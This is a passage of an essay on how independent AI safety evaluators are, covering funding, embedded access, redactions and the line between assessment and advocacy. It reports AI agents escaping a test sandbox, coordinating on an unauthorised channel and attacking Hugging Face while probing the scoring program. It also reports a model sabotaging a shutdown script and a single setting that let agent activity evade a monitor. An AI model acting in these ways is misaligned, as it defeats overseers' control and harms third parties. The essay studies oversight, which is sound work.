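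Epoch then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model does much better on the roughly 240 other problems, it may have learned their solutions in training. This check is worthwhile but not very sensitive. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points could be due to chance.

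In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that the company cheated. It reflects the choice of model version more than the funding. Still, for four months the only published score came from the company that had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers.

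### An unpaid investigation: the attack on Hugging Face

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It therefore has no fees to lose, but it still depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She runs an evaluation company herself, but METR's experience supports her claim.

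In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set only on the last visit.

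Charnock and colleagues report that they couldn't question the model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Even so, METR's report of August 2026 was embarrassing for OpenAI. It described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. But the public would have struggled to learn how the agents had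 cooperated without someone who had access inside OpenAI.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by the findings. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

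This is unusually direct evidence that unpaid evaluators also make allowances for the company that gives them access. Changes of emphasis, like those in the expert-witness experiment, are hard for readers to detect. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, which most evaluators in their position could have kept private.

OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two non-profits, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

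### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's. He made the promise in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access" too. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI later endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

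The companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets, but it could make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

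Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said its practice was to redact confidential information. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. By 8 October, one of Reuters' sources thought Anthropic had become more flexible.

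#### METR at Anthropic

A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and its model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms.

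METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does. A company may reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before trusting it with secrets. But starting evaluators in a lower tier also gives them a reason to be agreeable in their first report, when they hope to be promoted.

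David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisers, doubts that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR's assurance that AI companies and their executives don't fund it doesn't cover investors. The possible bias could run in two directions, because alarming findings about AI in general would support Amodei's call for a slower pace, while alarming findings about Anthropic's safeguards would embarrass him. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are therefore easier to trust than a finding that supports both the company's reputation and its policy.

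#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements provide access to some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that they don't provide access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may discourage employees from raising concerns about the company.

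Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a sensible protection, because readers can at least see that there was something to confirm. Transluce's terms are stricter, and it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny.

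OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The agreements improve on testing a finished model from outside but fall well short of what Altman promised. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would struggle to learn what was going on.

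### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic planned for its first embedded evaluator to be Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

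Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a larger conflict of interest than the fees. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion Accenture earns. Faculty is much smaller, so the money would matter more to the people doing the evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, involving about 30,000 Accenture staff, to sell and deploy Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The partnership made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*.

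If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product that its parent company, Accenture, recommends to clients. Accenture has some reason to want the truth, since a dangerous model could harm those clients and its own reputation. But that reason is weaker for faults that customers wouldn't notice, such as those that appear only during training or inside Anthropic.

When Anthropic announced METR's access, it listed independence among its conditions for evaluating advanced models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture's business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that condition, however good Faculty's testers are.

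### Which safeguards the agreements contain

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set out minimum conditions for embedded work. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter with similar conditions, in which evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. An evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings.

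Charnock and colleagues adopt these conditions and add detail. They want evaluators to disclose and manage conflicts of interest, publish a detailed report at least quarterly, and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The company would have to give a reason whenever it refused a request for information. Evaluators who found something serious would report it to a named senior employee and then, if necessary, to the board.

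Charnock and colleagues discuss rotating evaluators between reviews, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at the company, but leave both out of their main recommendations. Rotation stops evaluators from growing too close to the people they assess, but newcomers need time to learn how a company's systems work, and there are few qualified people to rotate. They suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who are not embedded could periodically review the findings instead. This may be difficult at Anthropic, where, according to Clubic, even METR staff who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

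The agreements contain some of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator controls publication | Yes, apart from defined redactions | No, it needs approval | Not settled when announced | It controls its conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence |
| Evaluator can comment on redactions | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
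| No other significant business with the developer | None reported | None reported | No, its parent is a major customer and partner | None reported, though they have done research together |
| No payment that depends on the findings | METR takes no money from AI companies | Not reported | Not reported, though Anthropic pays directly | Not reported |
| Rotation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

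METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the proposals. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a good rule against hiding unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. A reader might then learn that Apollo is concerned without being able to judge whether the concern is justified.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an "exit clause", which would let a company block a report if it disclosed the evaluation's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. Readers could treat the missing report as a bad sign, but they couldn't tell whether the problem was a minor embarrassment or a serious danger. The paper's final recommendation, that companies should not be able to block publication, is better.

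### The auditors promised in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, and the companies promised to have external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The one-page document doesn't explain how the reviews should work.

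So far the companies have chosen the evaluators themselves. OpenAI presented its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, which it describes as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But thezvi points out that none of the four evaluations checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An ordinary auditor would probably start there. Transluce, for example, could find that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent without learning whether managers delay a release when a model fails them. (OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027 that will include information on how test results affect releases.)

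The accord also gives an administration that doesn't want new regulation a convenient answer when people ask who checks the companies: the auditors do. The companies can cite the accord for the same purpose. This would reassure others only if the auditors had the right to report that a company had refused them something important. Even then, a company could discourage such a report if it were free to replace its auditor the following year.

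### Whether close access finds more

Developers argue that evaluators learn more from inside a company than from outside it. The best evidence is METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system mislabel an agent's activity, which then largely escaped monitoring. It judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

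An outsider with ordinary access to the model would have had almost no chance of finding either fault. A company also couldn't easily build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, because those systems change constantly. Working on site can even be safer, because the evaluator uses the company's computers and doesn't need to take secrets off site or connect over the internet.

This evidence is limited because nobody has compared embedded and distant evaluators on the same systems, and METR had only one person at Anthropic. More importantly, Anthropic had good reason to want these bugs found, since it could fix them in a day and take credit for looking. A finding that delayed a valuable model by six months would be a harder test of the arrangement.

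Close access can help even if the company restricts what evaluators publish. For example, a company's safeguards might have ten serious faults. A distant evaluator finds two and publishes both. An embedded evaluator finds eight, reports them all to the company and may publish three. The company can then fix eight faults instead of two, and the public learns of three instead of two. But readers of the embedded evaluator's report may think there are only three faults, unless the evaluator discloses that the report omits some. Embedding evaluators therefore probably improves safety inside the company more than it improves the public's ability to judge the company.

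Embedding evaluators with developers could also draw them away from dangers that aren't visible inside a developer's offices. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded work will make evaluation serve developers rather than everyone else. In their example, the same model could draft emails or screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent check. Six evaluators at Anthropic would have difficulty finding out whether an employer's screening system rejects qualified people.

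Developers have some good reasons for caution. Evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to their work, and a court can order them to hand over their notes. Such an order is a realistic possibility for OpenAI, which California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing these risks with measures such as company computers, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. They accept that some risk to a company's reputation is unavoidable, since an evaluation that could never embarrass the company wouldn't reassure anyone.

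Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. American regulators keep examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets and at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Banks and power companies don't choose these people and can't remove them for writing a harsh report. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. METR's team works inside Anthropic much as an examiner would, but Anthropic has no legal duty to let it stay. A law that guaranteed evaluators access regardless of what they had reported would let them work closely with a company without having to please it.

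## What separates assessment from advocacy

A law that protects evaluators from a company can't stop them from promoting a policy of their own. An evaluator who can't be fired might still choose tests to bring about or prevent a ban. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell assessment from advocacy, in which evaluators select and present evidence to bring about a chosen policy.

Put simply, assessment states facts and advocacy states values. "The model helped 14 of 50 novices" is a fact, while "the government should ban it" depends on values. Many philosophers of science have defended a more careful version, the ideal of value-free science. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) explains that, under this ideal, a scientist's moral and political values may influence the choice of topic but not the judgement of how well the evidence supports a claim. A testing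 centre may study biological weapons because its staff fear them, but that fear shouldn't affect their conclusions.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argued that nobody can keep to this ideal. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Tests of statistical significance don't avoid the problem, because the usual threshold is a convention about how many false alarms to tolerate.

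For example, suppose that tests leave a 15% chance that a new model is dangerous. Two ministries must each decide whether to call it dangerous, which would delay its release. The health ministry thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the technology ministry thinks it would be three times as bad. If delaying a safe model costs one unit, the expected costs are:

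| | Health ministry | Technology ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of release | 0.15 × 19 = 2.85 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Expected cost of delay | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |
| Verdict | Dangerous | Safe enough |
| Chance of danger that would justify a delay | Above 5% | Above 25% |

More generally, if *p* is the chance of danger and a missed danger is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, delay is better when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is above 1/(*k* + 1). The two ministries agree on every fact about the model, but an outsider who saw only their verdicts would think they disagreed about the evidence.

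Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might be for children or for pet monkeys. The claim that the batch contains no active virus doesn't specify who will receive it, so no single amount of evidence is enough to accept the claim. Similarly, a 15% chance of danger might be low enough to let a few security researchers use a model but too high for a public release. On Jeffrey's view, the testers should report the 15% and leave the decision to the ministries.

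Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and so has still made a value judgement. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone can be 15% confident of a claim without first deciding whether 15% is exactly right.

The philosopher Heather Douglas made a stronger argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She examined research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists had counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. Counting the doubtful cases raises more false alarms, but leaving them out misses more cancers. Pathologists make this choice before anyone calculates a probability, so Jeffrey's advice doesn't remove it. AI evaluators make similar choices when they grade a model's answers. If 12 answers out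 of 100 are clearly harmful and another 10 are borderline, the model's failure rate is 12% or 22%, depending on whether the evaluator counts the borderline answers.

Reporting both figures would solve the problem if the evaluators had only one such choice to make. But five choices with two options each would produce 32 versions of the result, and someone would have to decide which to put in the summary.

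Philosophers still disagree about how far the argument goes. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* contends that Douglas and other defenders have not refuted Jeffrey, or Isaac Levi's objection that people need value judgements to decide how to act but not what to believe. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. This narrower claim seems right, and it covers most AI evaluators. A minister will ask whether the model is safe enough to release, and an adviser who reduces 32 estimates to one sentence has to consider which mistake would be worse.

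Even an honest assessment contains value judgements, so the absence of values cannot be what separates assessment from advocacy. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas offered a better test. Values may play an indirect role, by helping to decide how much evidence to require, but not a direct one, in which wanting a claim to be true counts as a reason to believe it. The technology ministry in the example passes this test, since it would change its verdict if the chance of danger rose to 30%. A ministry that claimed to care about the danger but would still say "safe enough" at 90% would be advocating.

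A body could get around this by raising its threshold whenever the evidence approached it. Publishing the threshold before the test would prevent that, but it wouldn't settle who should choose the threshold. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought the legitimacy of such thresholds depends partly on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge. If a body tied to a policy conclusion set its threshold in private, the process would be neither.

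### The honest broker and the stealth advocate

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An expert who had found the 15% chance of danger could take any of them:

- The pure scientist publishes the figure and takes no interest in what ministers do with it.
- The science arbiter answers ministers' factual questions, such as whether a filter would lower the figure.
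- The issue advocate argues for one option, such as a delay.
- The honest broker sets out several options and what would probably follow from each.

Pielke considers open advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he objects to the stealth issue advocate, who promotes one option while claiming only to report the science. People then trust a political preference as they would a scientific finding, and opponents start to attack the science because that is the easiest way to defeat the policy. A minister who says "the tests show" there is no need for regulation is engaging in stealth advocacy, and so is a campaigner who says the science demands a pause.

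It is hard to be an honest broker. Nobody can list every option, so an expert can promote one by leaving out its best rival. If a list contains "release now" and "ban the model", but not "wait three months and test it again", many ministers would choose to release it. Pielke recognised that one person would struggle to be an honest broker, and thought a committee with varied views could do it better. This helps only if the person who appoints the committee wants varied views, which the US energy secretary apparently didn't when he picked his climate panel.

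Stealth advocacy is also difficult to prove, because it depends on the expert's intent. The allegiance studies suggest that biased experts can be sincere, so the label is easy to use against anyone whose findings are inconvenient. Michael Kratsios came close to using it when he said that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST. The common standards he called for in the same talk would help more, because outsiders can compare a test with a standard more easily than they can discover a motive.

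CAISI's mandate is a problem under Pielke's scheme because it makes the centre a science arbiter when it tests models and an issue advocate when it resists foreign regulation. One office can do both jobs, but it should state in each document which one it is doing.

### The argument against tied bodies

People who distrust tied bodies often make some version of this argument:

1. The tie shapes the assessment.
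2. Outsiders can't correct for it.
3. The findings therefore deserve little weight.
4. Less committed assessors are available.
5. Governments and the public should therefore use those assessors instead.

The tie doesn't shape every assessment. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on most tests, for example, didn't suit its government. The evidence is also indirect, since the experiments on allegiance tested other professions. But those experiments make bias likely enough that outsiders should expect some, especially in the choice of questions and the wording of summaries. Kalkar and colleagues recommend treating bias as a foreseeable problem to manage, and warn against assuming that a separate organisation or good credentials will prevent it. Their advice applies equally to evaluators without an obvious tie.

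Outsiders can correct for some of this bias by rerunning a public test on a free model or ignoring a minister's comments on the results. They can't correct for a test that nobody ran. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives an example involving AI models that secretly favour somebody. The executive branch of the US government has every reason to check whether a model it uses favours the company that built it, but no such incentive to check whether the model favours the executive branch itself. If nobody runs that second check, a reader could discount every report the government published and still learn nothing about the danger.

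It is also too strong to say that a tied body's findings deserve little weight, because that depends on what it finds. Take the two bodies whose invented error rates appeared earlier in the table of 1,000 models, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated:

| What the two bodies report | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Independent body says "safe", tied body says nothing | 2.6% |
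| Both say "safe" | 1.8% |
| Independent body says "safe", tied body says "dangerous" | 44% |

When an evaluation body is tied to a policy conclusion that favors reassuring findings, its reassurance adds little to an independent body's. A warning from it is much stronger evidence, because it would prefer not to give one. A government that ignored the tied body would lose very little reassurance, but it would also miss any such warning.

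The claim that less committed assessors are available is the weakest part of the argument. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design, such as those that would license and assign evaluators, don't exist yet or have no mandate for the job. The Foundation for American Innovation goes further, saying that every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models is inside the executive branch. This exaggerates, since METR and UK AISI both examine such models, though it may be closer to the truth for the government's own secret uses of AI. The alternatives also have drawbacks. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) sorts hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and concludes that each approach involves a tradeoff between access and credibility.

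Even if good alternatives existed, the argument wouldn't show that they should replace the tied body. A government can let the tied body run the tests and have independent reviewers examine the results. Buck Shlegeris, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Some participants in the risk-modelling workshop wanted a similar division, with developers producing a basic risk model and outside evaluators challenging or extending it using their own information.

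Nobody should rely on reassurance from an evaluation body tied to a fixed policy conclusion until someone without the same tie has had a chance to check it and to ask the questions the body left out. In an emergency there may be no time for this. A minister can then reasonably act on the body's report, as long as she remembers that its "safe" verdict is only weak evidence of safety.

### Four hard cases

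#### Campaign groups that run sound tests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI. It organised the 2023 open letter that Yoshua Bengio signed, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies using 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for "existential safety", which includes having a plan to control AI that is more capable than people.

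Much of the index consists of facts readers can check, such as whether a company has published its whistleblower policy. The institute's campaigning doesn't make those facts less reliable, but the grades depend more on its outlook. A company that expects superintelligence to be decades away would get a poor mark for having no plan to control it, even if its present products were very safe. If an imaginary company earned a B (3 points) in five subjects and a D (1 point) in existential safety, the D would lower its average from 3.0 to about 2.7, or roughly from a B to a B−. The choice of subjects therefore affects the overall grade, but only modestly in this example. The effect would be larger if the institute gave existential safety extra weight.

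Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, studies dangerous AI behaviour partly to warn policymakers and the public. In May 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Newspapers covered the result widely. Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a version of the test and argued that the instructions had been ambiguous, because they also told the model to finish its tasks. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some models still resisted.

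Palisade had a reason to prefer an alarming explanation, and a developer's employees had a reason to prefer a harmless one. But Palisade had published its code, so the two sides could argue about the wording of a prompt rather than each other's motives. Readers learned more from the exchange than from either side alone. They learned that the original result was real and that it depended partly, but not entirely, on the instructions.

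#### Evaluators who think like developers

Some evaluators have no formal tie to a company but know its staff socially and share their views. Bogen and colleagues (2026), whom Kalkar and colleagues quote, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and employees of the leading AI companies. They say the two groups often belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture".

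Overlap among regulators, evaluators and funders with an interest in the subject is easy to find. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) has authors from the European Commission's AI Office, METR and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. One author declares funding from Coefficient Giving, and another declares a financial stake in Irregular. Nothing in these disclosures shows that the paper is wrong, and experts in a small field will often know each other.

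In a monoculture, evaluators and developers who worry about the same catastrophes may exaggerate them and overlook other harms, such as a screening system that rejects qualified job applicants. Their agreement is also less informative. If two evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous models will get past both. If they learned the same methods from the same people and always make the same mistakes, 10% will get past both, the same share that would get past one evaluator alone.

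Shared views aren't always a sign of bias, because people may agree after seeing the same strong evidence, as most climate scientists do. The critics have preferences too. Bogen told Mother Jones that companies won't fix the problems without "really robust interventions" (*Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026). The sensible response is to include evaluators with different views of AI risk and see whether they reach the same result. Excluding people because of their friends would shrink the field without making it more varied.

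#### A developer that tests models and drafts laws

Anthropic tests its own models and a rival's, and it also proposes how the government should regulate both. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models, though it found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well on some tests of resistance to jailbreaking. Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini went against its commercial interest, which makes the praise more credible. Each company can also dispute the other's findings, which discourages exaggeration, although both may soften their criticism.

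In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if the danger exceeded a high threshold of casualties or damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and the department could then ask a judge to stop the model.

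Mother Jones fairly objects that this would leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud, but it overstates the point by claiming that the government couldn't regulate a model below the threshold. Anthropic says the bill would also make developers test their models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER AI Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

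A company is entitled to propose laws, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating this one. But a developer knows how its models perform on tests the public hasn't seen, so it could propose a threshold they would stay below. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. Its test results can still be good evidence about its models, but its views on what the law should count as dangerous deserve the same scrutiny as any other company's lobbying.

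#### An institute that recommends a policy

Evaluators often get asked what the government should do. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, about a month after METR reported on the Hugging Face attack. Refusing to discuss policy at such hearings would waste knowledge that few other witnesses have.

An institute can recommend a policy without damaging its assessment if readers can accept the finding while rejecting the recommendation. The imaginary testing centre could report that bypassing the new model's safeguards raises novices' success rate from 28% to 50%, and then recommend requiring developers to have a licence. A reader who thinks licences are useless could still use the two figures. If the centre reported only that the model was "too dangerous to release without a licence", that reader could not separate the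 finding from the recommendation.

A recommendation may also need more support than a test finding can provide. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. An institute that calls for licensing has to assume something about how novices behave outside the laboratory, and it should state that assumption.

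Reporting findings before making recommendations keeps the recommendations from influencing the first report, but not later ones. After the centre has campaigned for licences for five years, a finding that the models no longer help novices would be embarrassing. Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this by barring independent verification organisations from deciding which risks need regulation. A less drastic solution is to have different people write the recommendations, so that the testers don't have to defend them.

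### Tests an outsider can apply

These cases suggest four questions that an outsider can ask about any evaluation body, whatever policy it favours.

One test of whether a body is assessing or advocating is whether it could have reached the opposite finding, published it and survived. This is a practical version of Douglas's rule that a preference can't replace evidence. The best evidence that a body could have done so is an earlier unwelcome finding whose authors kept their jobs, access and funding.

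An evaluation body should record the comparison it will make, its grading rules and its threshold for calling a model dangerous before it sees any results.

**Does it keep recommendations apart from findings?** A reader with different values should be able to take the probability and reach a different decision.

The most important question is whether others can repeat the work, because a successful repetition doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If secrecy prevents the public from repeating a test, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat it.

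Applied to five bodies, the questions give mixed results:

| Body | Opposite finding possible? | Question fixed in advance? | Recommendations kept apart? | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes for Chinese models, but unproven for American ones | It reported choosing its tests in advance for DeepSeek V4, which outsiders can't verify | Poorly in 2025, better in 2026 | Partly, since the Chinese models and some tests are public |
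| UK AISI | Yes for American models, but less clear for British ones | Its remit is public, but its plans for particular tests usually aren't | Not fully, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister | Partly, since its testing software is free but many of the models are not public |
| METR inside Anthropic | Yes on paper, though Anthropic could end its access | Not reported | Mostly, since Anthropic decides what to do about the findings | Only by someone with similar access |
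| UN panel | Probably, since members serve fixed terms and may not take instructions | Its mandate is public, but it hasn't explained how it chose its topics | Mostly, apart from its support for a UN platform | Readers can check its sources but not how it weighed them |
| AI Safety Index | Good grades are possible, but would fit badly with the institute's campaign | It publishes its indicators, but outsiders can't tell when it settled them | Partly, since readers can separate the indicators from the advice | Yes for most of the facts, less so for the grades |

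Outsiders can repeat the campaign group's work more easily than METR's work inside Anthropic, although METR is probably closer to the truth about what happens there. Combining the answers into a single score would hide what a reader most needs to know, which is whether a body is well informed but hard to check, or easy to check but one-sided.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. CAISI and UK AISI could deposit each test plan with an outside body before testing starts and publish it with the results. The Future of Life Institute could publish the next edition's indicators before collecting evidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to explain what level of agreement it counts as a consensus and how it handles minority views, which would take a few pages and some difficult discussions.

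An evaluation body that knows how outsiders judge its independence could try to pass their tests for show. A centre that wanted to protect domestic companies could publish minor criticisms of their models, such as poor arithmetic or clumsy refusals, and cite them as proof of its impartiality. Outsiders should therefore look for findings that make the body's preferred policy harder to defend.
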